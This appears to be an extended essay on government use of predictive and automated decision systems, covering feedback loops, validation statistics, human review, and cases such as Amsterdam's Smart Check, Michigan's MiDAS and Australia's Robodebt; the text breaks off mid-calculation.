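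A system can still be wrong after retraining stops changing its predictions. The tax office's records would support its 4 percent figure even if 8 percent of returns were fraudulent. In the patrol example, the predictions settle once every visit goes to B, because all the new records then come from B. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers for this reason. It also distinguishes learning, which means predicting people as they are, from steering, which means changing people so that the predictions come true. Either can reduce a system's error, so rewarding accuracy alone doesn't protect a small business that fails because an agency treated it as likely to fail.

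Systems already in use can strongly steer people's behavior. *Performative Power* (2022) draws on data from a search-advertising market, where moving an advertisement from the second position to the first increased clicks by 0.0048 per viewing, or about 21 percent. An agency that ranks cases for its staff may direct their attention in a similar way, though the advertising data is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

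The condition on ε fails when officials act only on scores above a threshold, because a tiny change in the model can then make a large difference to a case near the threshold. Suppose the pipeline agency sends extra maintenance crews to every segment with a forecast above 4.8 percent, and the crews prevent all the failures. A model retrained on the new records will forecast a low risk for those segments, so the agency will withdraw the crews and the failures will return. In the 2020 paper's simplest example of this problem, the model alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists.

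Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual assumptions that limit a model's influence "patently false in practice". They show that an institution can do without these assumptions by choosing at random among several models. The mix can be stable on average no matter how strongly predictions affect people. The number of models the institution must try grows roughly in proportion to the number of adjustable settings. Earlier methods needed far more models for high precision, but each trial still means using a model on the public and waiting to see how people respond. Farina and Perdomo note that even a large social media platform might manage only a few dozen new models a year. An agency that chose models at random would also have to explain to two identical claimants why it had judged them by different models.

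An agency may know little about how its predictions affect its data, as Wisconsin's school system shows. From 2012 to 2023, its Dropout Early Warning System rated the dropout risk of pupils in grades 6 to 9 as low, moderate or high, using more than 40 facts about each pupil. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the state gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did. If a high-risk pupil graduated, the state could not tell from its records whether the warning was wrong or a teacher had acted on it. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2025) question whether even accurate predictions about individual pupils add much where inequality drives the outcomes.

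### Regulations that update themselves

Cuéllar and Huq imagine a self-adjusting pollution standard, a regulation written as a reinforcement-learning algorithm. In another example, a law sets the goal of slowing an epidemic as much as possible, and an algorithm keeps revising who gets the vaccine. Such rules could respond faster than officials can amend ordinary ones. But Cuéllar and Huq worry that the rules might drift in harmful ways if someone specifies the reward badly or adversaries disrupt the system.

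A hypothetical standard shows how these dangers can combine. It limits each factory to 100 tonnes of a pollutant a quarter. Every quarter the algorithm tries slightly tighter and looser limits and keeps whichever scores best, where the score is the value of the pollution avoided minus the costs that factories report. The factories soon learn to report high costs whenever the limit tightens. If the algorithm responds by loosening the limit by 2 percent a quarter, the limit will reach about 149 tonnes after five years. This happens because the score treats reported costs as real costs. The software still maximises its score as the law requires, and the factories have not tampered with it.

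Perdomo and colleagues treat this kind of gaming as a special case of performative prediction. It is harder to deal with in a regulation because the same drift could be legitimate. If energy prices had doubled, real costs might have risen, and the legislature might have wanted a looser limit. Cuéllar and Huq leave open whether drift distorts a law or calls for experts, politically accountable officials and interest groups to get involved again. Optimists expect such laws to make the work of these groups unnecessary. An agency that raised an ordinary limit by 49 percent would normally have to publish a proposal and answer objections. Here the legislature would have approved the method once, and the limit would then have changed twenty times without a proposal.

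### What the safeguards need from people

A defender of the 2017 argument can reply that officials have several ways to stop a feedback loop. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) suggests comparing how strongly a system's predictions change its surroundings with how serious those changes would be. This comparison would help an agency decide where to use these remedies.

Many government systems do not learn while they are in use. Staff install a trained model and leave it unchanged until the next version, so its standards cannot drift in the meantime. But the frozen system's decisions still shape the next version's training data. The software in the patrol table was frozen for a year at a time, and it still went wrong. Freezing helps only if someone uses the time between versions to find out which new records exist because of the system's own decisions.

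An agency can also require an official to approve each retrained version. If she compares it only with the previous version, her approval will mean little, because B's share of visits in the patrol example never changes by more than about 2.4 percentage points in a year. Checking accuracy on the latest records will not reveal the problem either. The version that sends 87 percent of patrols to B predicts that about 87 percent of recorded crimes will be in B, and about 88 percent are. She needs a fixed comparison, such as the first version or a survey of crime victims, and the authority to reject a version that has passed its technical tests.

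Random sampling counters the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues note that an officer who went to a district chosen at random each day would eventually learn the true rates. A police force could reserve one day in ten for random visits and train its software only on data from those days. Reliably telling a rate of 10 percent from one of 11 percent would still take about 15,000 random visits to each district, but far fewer would show that B does not have nine times as much crime as A. Random days are hard to keep when patrols are short, or after a serious crime in a district that the officer would otherwise have visited. A police chief has to defend these days in advance because they will seem wasteful afterwards.

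Cuéllar and Huq suggest "tripwires", preset thresholds that halt a system when it crosses them, to guard against excessive coercion, capture by private interests and violations of rights. A legislature could, for instance, suspend the pollution algorithm if its limit moved more than 10 percent from the 100 tonnes first enacted. If the limit rose 2 percent each quarter, the suspension would come in the fifth quarter, long before the limit reached 149 tonnes. This tripwire works because anyone can measure how far the limit has moved. Capture and unfairness are harder to measure, and a tripwire for them could be as poor a proxy as the objective function it was meant to guard against. Somebody independent of the system must also collect the figures, because if the tripwire relied on the factories' own emissions reports, they could misreport to avoid triggering it.

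A halted system also needs a replacement. Cuéllar and Huq propose that the law might require periodic audits for bias and rescind any regulation that fails one. The regulation's supporters would then have a strong reason to make sure it passes, but if rescinding it left no pollution limit, the factories would have an equally strong reason to make it fail. The statute would therefore have to set an interim limit, and the agency would have to keep enough inspectors who know how to enforce it.

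## Validation: testing a system against the truth

Audits and tripwires help only if somebody can tell when a system is wrong. That takes validation, which means comparing a system's outputs with the truth, both before an agency starts using it and during its use. The 2017 argument relies on people doing this. Amsterdam carefully validated a system for screening welfare applications, then abandoned it. Officials in Michigan and Australia used software to accuse or bill hundreds of thousands of people before establishing whether it was right.

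### What a good test includes

A system that has learned from 10,000 old benefit files can score well on those files by memorising their quirks. Programmers therefore hold some files back, fit the system to the rest, and measure its test error, which is how often it is wrong on the held-back files. Holding back the newest files is safer than holding back a random selection, because the system will have to judge future claims.

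The testers also need a reliable source of truth. For a handwritten zip code, anyone can check the envelope. For a benefit claim, the truth may depend on old payslips, an interview and a legal judgement, and the file often contains only what an earlier official decided. If that official was wrong, the testers will mark a system correct for repeating the mistake.

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. A system that is wrong about 2 percent of all claimants may be wrong about 11 percent of a minority that makes up a tenth of them, and 1 percent of the rest. Testers therefore have to measure errors separately for each group, which requires knowing who belongs to it.

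Even a thorough test of a system is not enough for an agency to decide whether to adopt it, because the officials it would replace also make mistakes. Coglianese and Lai suggest running the software alongside those officials for a time. They also want agencies to keep validating a system early in its use, before permanently losing the people who could do the work without it.

### How many cases to check

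Suppose a system's true error rate is p, and staff check n of its decisions, picked at random. The chance that they find no error is (1 − p)^n. With an error rate of 1 percent and 300 decisions, this is about 5 percent. If staff check 300 decisions and find nothing wrong, they can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. In general, after n checks without an error,

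p < 3/n, approximately

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that a system errs less than once in a thousand decisions, staff must check 3,000 decisions and find no errors. If they must show this for each of ten groups, they need 30,000 checks. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so an agency that finds one mistake in 300 cases can only say the error rate is below 1.6 percent.

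These numbers are minimums. An agency that wants to be 95 percent sure about all ten groups at once needs about 530 clean checks per group, instead of 300, to rule out a 1 percent error rate. The formula also assumes that checkers catch every error. If they catch only half, 300 clean checks show only that the error rate is below 2 percent.

### What successful appeals measure

Agencies already know what share of appeals claimants win, but this figure is a poor substitute for test error because it covers only appealed decisions. Two invented agencies, whose appeals go to a tribunal that is always right, show how misleading it can be.

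| | Agency with clear notices | Agency whose notices go astray |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions against claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 500 | 5,000 |
| Wrong decisions that claimants appeal | 400 | 100 |
| Correct decisions that claimants appeal | 100 | 100 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 80% | 50% |
| True error rate | 5% | 50% |

The second agency is wrong ten times as often but loses a smaller share of its appeals. Appeals also reveal almost nothing about mistakes in a claimant's favour, because claimants don't appeal when they receive benefits they shouldn't have.

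People often confuse the share of a system's decisions overturned on appeal with its overall error rate. OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gave Michigan's software a "92% error rate" because only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. A later review of cases that nobody had appealed put the error rate for fully automatic findings at 85 percent. The two figures were close, but the appeals alone could not have shown that.

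### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews the application and passes it to an investigator if it seems suspicious. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit her home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), they find no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigate. In 2019 the city began to design a machine learning system, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations, find errors in a higher share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

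The city had reason to be careful, because an algorithm had helped the national government wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of child-benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Smart Check's designers chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and they left out gender, nationality and age. The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

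Amsterdam trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so its source of truth was the judgement of earlier investigators, which the city admitted was partly subjective. The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the people it flagged, but those people faced no consequences. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives error rates for the first version of the model, and these differ greatly depending on what is counted.

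| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants needing no investigation whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures, but a flag was more likely to be mistaken if the applicant was Dutch. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications in these data needed investigating, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch ones. When groups differ in this way, making an imperfect model equal on one measure will generally leave it unequal on another. More testing could not settle which measure to equalise, so the city had to choose. It chose the share of all applicants in each group whom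 the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

On that measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the designers changed the weight of past cases in training. Among cases that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and among the rest they did the opposite. The gap almost disappeared. However, Lighthouse Reports found that parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, were now at a greater disadvantage. Before the live trial, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, listed fairer treatment and better judgement than staff among the model's advantages.

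In the spring and summer of 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations, was hardly any better than caseworkers at picking the right cases, and had reversed its earlier bias. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. According to the city's own account on Openresearch.amsterdam, however, the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The published descriptions differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the trial. If they did not, the city could not directly compare the model with the caseworkers.

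Part of the trouble probably came from the training data. More than half of the past investigations used for training had a positive label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of ordinary applicants. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of the applications that need investigating and wrongly flags 20 percent of the others. If half of 1,000 applications need investigating, the model flags 500 and is right about 400 of them. If only 70 need it, the model flags 242 and is right about 56. The model tells the two kinds apart equally well in both cases, but the share of its flags that are right falls from 80 to 23 percent. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold could easily have fixed the excess flags, though it finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

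Chance may explain some of that reversal. If the trial had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, a gap of this size would appear about one time in six even with no underlying difference. Detecting such a gap reliably would take about 3,200 people of each sex, so the city was right to be unsure, at least about gender.

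In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. In March 2022, before most of this testing, the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives, had told the city to stop. It argued that screening everybody was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

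Amsterdam is good evidence that validation can stop a system, but the test stopped this one only because an elected official acted on the results. The software still worked and the project's staff wanted another twelve months to improve it, so another alderman could have read the same results and continued. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, alderman Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No finite test can provide certainty, so even a perfectly fair model would have failed that condition.

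### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency was far less cautious. In October 2013 it began to use the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud by people who had claimed unemployment benefit. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how it worked:

1. The software compared what employers reported paying with what claimants had reported earning.
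2. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that she no longer used.
3. If she did not reply within 10 days, or 14 by post, it recorded that she had intentionally deceived the agency. Some answers led to the same finding even if she said that she had made an honest mistake.
4. It demanded repayment along with a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
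5. If she neither appealed nor paid, it went on to seize her tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of her wages.

The first step was already unreliable because employers reported wages by the quarter and the software spread them evenly over the weeks, as the District Court explains in another opinion. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $7,800, which the software turns into $600 a week, so she appears to have hidden $600 in each of the seven weeks when she claimed benefits.

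The third step was worse because the software could not establish what a claimant had intended. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a demand for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. A consulting firm had advised the agency to use the software only to recommend decisions and to have an examiner review each one. The firm had also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find people guilty of fraud.

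The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In 2016 it looked again at 22,427 of them and found that 20,965, or 93 percent, were wrong, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). This first batch was not necessarily typical. The most complete figures are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed:

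| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

This comes to about 44,000 reversals. Claimants had appealed in only 4,955 other cases, about 7 percent of the total, so appeals would never have shown the scale of the problem. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received money she was not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. By that account, the system was usually wrong about intent rather than about the overpayment. This hardly excuses the system, since the finding of intent led to the penalties.

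An error rate this high is easy to detect. If 85 percent of the automatic findings were wrong, the chance that five picked at random would all be right is less than one in 10,000. One official could have discovered the problem in the first week by phoning to check a few cases.

Correcting the errors took years. The agency accused Grant Bauserman in December 2014, and he protested within the time limit. It still seized his tax refund the next June and did not accept that he had done nothing wrong until September 2015, as the Supreme Court of Michigan recounts in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state at first said it could not reopen cases more than a year old. The state finished its review in August 2017 and refunded $20.8 million. Bauserman's class action, which he filed in 2015, ended in January 2024 with a further $20 million for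 about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made the same mistake with averages on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, its welfare department compared the annual incomes people had declared to the tax office with the fortnightly incomes they had reported while on benefits. If someone could not explain a difference, which sometimes required payslips several years old, the department divided their annual income by 26 and billed them as though they had earned the same amount every fortnight. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such cases a year with employers. At its peak, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week.

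According to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. These figures do not give an ordinary error rate, because the debts were invalid for lack of proof, which averaging could not provide, and some of the people may well have owed something. The government said in early 2017 that about one in five people who received a first letter owed nothing. That figure counted only people who had managed to explain the difference, so it does not show how many of those who could not find their payslips, or simply paid, also owed nothing.

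The department had several warnings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had doubted the legality of averaging as early as 2014. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal or change its method, and other claimants could not rely on his rulings because the tribunal does not publish decisions at that level. The government conceded that averaging could not establish a debt only in November 2019, when it faced a case in the Federal Court. It began repaying people in 2020 and agreed to further compensation in 2025.

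Neither MiDAS's fraud findings nor Robodebt's debts depended on machine learning. Michigan's agency wrote MiDAS's rules itself, and the District Court called the software "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Robodebt's central operation was simple division. The two cases therefore show nothing about how accurate learning systems are, but they do show that an agency can take money from people for years without knowing whether its software is right.

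Learning systems may be safer in one respect, because their builders usually measure test error as part of the work, as Amsterdam's did. They are riskier in another, because an agency can find some mistakes only by testing the system on cases. A lawyer who read Michigan's rules could see that they counted a failure to respond as fraud, but nobody can find that kind of mistake by reading a random forest.

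### Whether officials do better

Coglianese and Lai argue that administrators should judge a system by whether it improves on the people who now do the job, not by whether it is perfect. They point out that American disability decisions vary markedly from one official to another, and that judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race. They cite estimates that machine learning could cut jailing before trial by up to 42 percent without increasing crime, and could increase the number of water polluters inspectors catch by as much as 600 percent. Both figures are projections, not results from working systems, and the data behind the first don't show what defendants whom judges kept in jail would have done if released.

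Amsterdam provides some of the best evidence for their view. The city tested its caseworkers as it had tested the model, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and foreigners. It then went back to relying on these caseworkers, without making them prove with certainty that they did not discriminate. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that going back to them was itself a decision in favour of a biased process. The city has promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

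Software is also easier to test than people are. An agency can run 3,000 files through it, change one fact in each, run them again and compare the results. Caseworkers get tired, remember earlier files and behave better when they know someone is watching.

However, two systems with the same error rate can do different amounts of harm. If 100 caseworkers each misjudge 5 percent of applicants for different reasons, someone misjudged by one caseworker may get a correct decision from another the next year. A single program with the same error rate will tend to misjudge the same people every time they apply. Software can also multiply the number of decisions, as Robodebt did. An agency that goes from 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week will make 52 times as many mistakes at the same error rate. A fair comparison would therefore measure how many people are harmed, how badly and for how long, as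 well as the error rate.

Coglianese and Lai would have agencies avoid automation unless they have adequate staff and computers, a precise goal, enough data, and data that match the people the system will be used on. Amsterdam's training data did not meet the last condition. Michigan's agency would have failed on its goal alone, because it wanted to find intentional fraud and its software could not detect intent.

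### The case against predicting people

For some critics, no test of this kind is enough. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), object to a whole class of systems, those that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and then make decisions about them on that basis. Developers defend such systems mainly by their accuracy. Wang and colleagues reply that this defence fails on its own terms, because seven flaws keep recurring:

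- A good prediction need not lead to a good decision, since the decision itself may change the outcome.
- The quantity the system predicts seldom matches what the decision-maker cares about.
- The people in the training data differ from those whom the system will judge.
- Nobody can predict many social outcomes well.
- Technical corrections cannot remove the causes of unequal performance between groups.
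- People have little real chance to contest a prediction.
- People change their behaviour in response to the system.

Wang and colleagues argue that these flaws are common and serious enough to justify a presumption against such systems, which a developer must overcome in each case. Testing can help with some of the flaws. A live trial can reveal a mismatch between the training data and the public, as it probably did in Amsterdam, and measure how well the system predicts. But a test that uses the wrong target will give a reassuring result, and a low error rate does not give a person a way to challenge the prediction about her.

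Hans de Zwart, who advised Amsterdam on Smart Check, made a similar objection. He thought it wrong to use data about past behaviour to judge future behaviour that nobody can really predict. His objection applies better to a model that predicts which teenagers will commit crimes than to Smart Check, which estimated whether a submitted application contained a mistake. An investigator could find out within weeks whether the estimate was right.

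The presumption also offers less guidance on what an agency should do instead. A caseworker who selects suspicious applications is making equally uncertain predictions, with less data and no record of her reasons. An agency that accepted this could investigate a random sample of applications, or use only facts that bear directly on the law, such as a missing bank statement. De Zwart suggested looking for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. If a prediction was wrong, somebody would receive an unnecessary letter, so the agency could tolerate a much higher error rate.

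Coglianese and Lai would let an agency adopt a system that outperforms its staff, while Wang and colleagues would make the developer first show that prediction is a suitable basis for the decision. The second standard seems right where a mistake can deprive someone of income or liberty, because a modest gain in accuracy may not justify basing the decision on a prediction that the person cannot challenge. Outperforming the present method is probably enough when an agency is choosing which factories to inspect. Under either standard, someone has to do the testing, and a law or an official has to make the standard binding.

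### Software that runs without a test

American law so far gives agencies only weak reasons to test a system before using it. Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer has identified. As the District Court describes it, that law requires some further basis for a finding but does not require anyone to measure how often the findings are wrong. The supervisors who ran the agency were also not held personally liable because, according to a summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated any clearly established law.

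A legislature could make testing a condition of use. For instance, automatic demands for money could have no legal effect until the agency has checked 300 random findings against payslips and published the result. The agency would then have to repeat the check each year or lose the authority to use the software. At three hours a case, each check would take one official about half a year. By comparison, Michigan paid out more than $40 million in refunds and compensation.

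An agency can switch on a system without validating it, even though the system needs validation to be reliable. MiDAS usually issued its automatic fraud findings at night, and it would have kept issuing them even if no one had ever checked one against a payslip.

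## Human review of automated decisions

Software like Michigan's will go on issuing wrong decisions until somebody intervenes. Coglianese and Lehr relied on humans' ability to reject an output or switch the whole system off. In most agencies, different people hold these two powers. A caseworker may be able to overturn one benefit decision but have no say over the software, while the head of the agency can stop the software but sees almost none of its decisions.

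### How many reviewers a system needs

Suppose an agency's software makes a million decisions a year and an official has to review each one. At five minutes a decision, the reviews take about 83,000 hours. An official who works 1,650 hours a year can do about 20,000 of them, so the agency needs about 50 reviewers. If it employs only five, they have thirty seconds for each decision, which is too little time to read the file.

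If the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases and the reviewers catch a fifth of its errors, they correct 10,000 of the 50,000 wrong decisions, and 4 percent of all decisions stay wrong. The real result will probably be worse, because reviewers also overturn some decisions that were right. Let e be the system's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. The error rate after review is then

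e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

| System's error rate (e) | Errors caught (d) | Correct decisions overturned (f) | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0% | 4% |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 4.95% |
| 1% | 20% | 1% | 1.79% |

In the second row, 50 people work for a year and barely change the error rate. In the third, the same people raise the error rate of a more accurate system. Reviewers also find it hard to stay alert when errors are rare. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each file gets through about 90 a day, so if the system errs once in a thousand cases, she will see an error about once every eleven working days.

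The agency could instead have its 50 reviewers spend 50 minutes on each of the 100,000 most doubtful cases. If those cases contained 60 percent of the errors and the reviewers caught 80 percent of them, they would correct 24,000 wrong decisions instead of 10,000. But nobody would review any of the other 20,000 wrong decisions, which had seemed safe, unless the agency also checked a random sample of the remaining cases.

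### Following advice and ignoring it

How many errors reviewers catch depends on how they treat a system's advice. Psychologists describe two opposite failures. Automation bias means following a system even when available information shows it is wrong. A reviewer may act on a mistaken warning, or miss a problem because the system gave none. Algorithm aversion means disregarding a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, often after seeing the system make a mistake.

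The evidence does not show that officials automatically follow software. In a series of Dutch experiments, researchers gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance along with evidence that contradicted it. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed predictions of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor this difference by ethnicity. It took place soon after the Dutch child-benefit scandal, which may have made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

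Dutch police officers were selective in a different way, trusting and following a system's recommendations when these matched their own intuition. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, tested them with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system and found that explaining the recommendations made no difference to the officers' trust. Officers like these may well reject some of a system's mistakes, but they will seldom accept a correct recommendation when their own intuition is wrong.

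Even advice that people often ignore can change who benefits from their decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained "generic" systems that used gender and nationality, and "fair" systems that did not, to predict who would do well.

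In an experiment, 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources each chose between candidates in 12 pairs. Some had no advice, while others had advice from either a fair system or a generic one. The researchers warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid participants according to how a chosen candidate had performed, and most would have earned significantly more by always following either system. Yet when a system rated one candidate two grades higher than the other, participants picked that candidate only about 55 percent of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic, discriminatory one.

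Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, and the participants' individual choices fit that description. But the advice affected the overall results. Without advice, participants favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair system, though the researchers found no reduction in bias by nationality. With the generic system, participants discriminated against women and Italians. An agency whose staff overruled software nearly half the time might conclude that they were firmly in control, even though the software had reversed the direction of their gender bias.

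University of Washington researchers found a similar result using simulated hiring advice, whose bias they modelled on their earlier study of three common AI systems. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three people to interview from five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified, and their choices came to reflect the bias in the advice.

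Advice from a language model may be harder to resist than a bare score, because the model can supply plausible reasons for a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. Half of the doctors received correct advice from a language model, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85 percent on average and the second about 73 percent. The trial was small and did not involve government decisions, but the doctors did worse with wrong advice even though they had been trained to use AI.

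### Screeners who corrected faulty scores

The best evidence for human review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that rates most calls from 1 to 20, using public records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home reaches 18, the tool labels an investigation "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip it.

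Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this error to test whether reviewers can recognise a system's mistakes. They calculated the scores that the tool should have given for 11,802 calls from before and after its introduction, and compared these with what staff decided.

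The staff clearly used the tool to choose which calls to investigate. They investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after they had it, but among calls that deserved the mandatory label, the share rose from 58 to 71 percent. They did not always follow the tool, though. They investigated 66 percent of all the calls it labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake.

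Staff did better when the fault made a family look safer than it was. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. After an investigation, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low and to 15 percent of the others, which suggests that staff chose well.

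This is good evidence that trained officials can catch errors in real, high-stakes work, but weaker evidence that they can protect people from false suspicion. Staff still investigated most of the families the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, and below the top scores they showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high. They also seem to have corrected individual errors without finding the fault that caused them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have found the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, though they might also have trusted that display and stopped checking the original records.

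### Judges with aims of their own

Reviewers may also reject accurate advice because they want something else. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, so that courts could divert those with low scores from prison and jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off for recommending diversion. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

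The scores therefore affected judges' decisions, but judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

Part of the explanation is that youth raised the tool's score, because young people reoffend more, while judges have long seen it as a reason for leniency. The tool made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older ones. Simulations suggest that the figure would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

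The policy failed to reduce crime or imprisonment. It still supports the 2017 argument rather well as an example of human control, because judges refused to let a forecast settle how much punishment a young person deserves. But it also shows that control by the people who review a system differs from control by the people who set its purpose. Virginia wanted to divert many more low-risk offenders, and its judges largely prevented this. Racial disparities also grew in the courts where scores had the most influence, partly because judges used their discretion more harshly against Black defendants than against White defendants with the same score.

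### Why the results differ

Allegheny's staff heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records, including facts that the tool had wrongly read as zeros. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants saw only the facts that the system might use, so they could weigh them differently but had no way to discover that one was wrong. A benefits reviewer who sees only the software's summary of a claim is in much the same position.

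Reviewers also need time and skill. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research that found that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too much on a system. The hotline's staff had time to inspect the records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether newcomers who had always worked with a score would do as well. If not, an agency's review could get worse each year as experienced staff retired, even if the software and the rules stayed the same.

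How much people trust software also depends on the kind of question it answers. Much of the research on automation bias concerns pilots, doctors and plant operators, who can in principle establish what is wrong with an engine or a patient. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts of what people will do, where every method makes many mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac found that even in ideal conditions their model explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. A judge who sees such forecasts fail may reasonably give them little weight, but an official checking whether two wage records match has less reason to distrust the software.

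Reviewers also care about who will take the blame. Suppose a caseworker believes that there is a probability q that a fraud warning is mistaken. If she follows it and is wrong, she suffers one unit of blame, because she did what the system advised. If she overrules it and is wrong, she suffers ten. Following the warning has an expected cost of q, and overruling it has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − q). She will protect herself by overruling it only if

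q > 10/11, or about 91 percent

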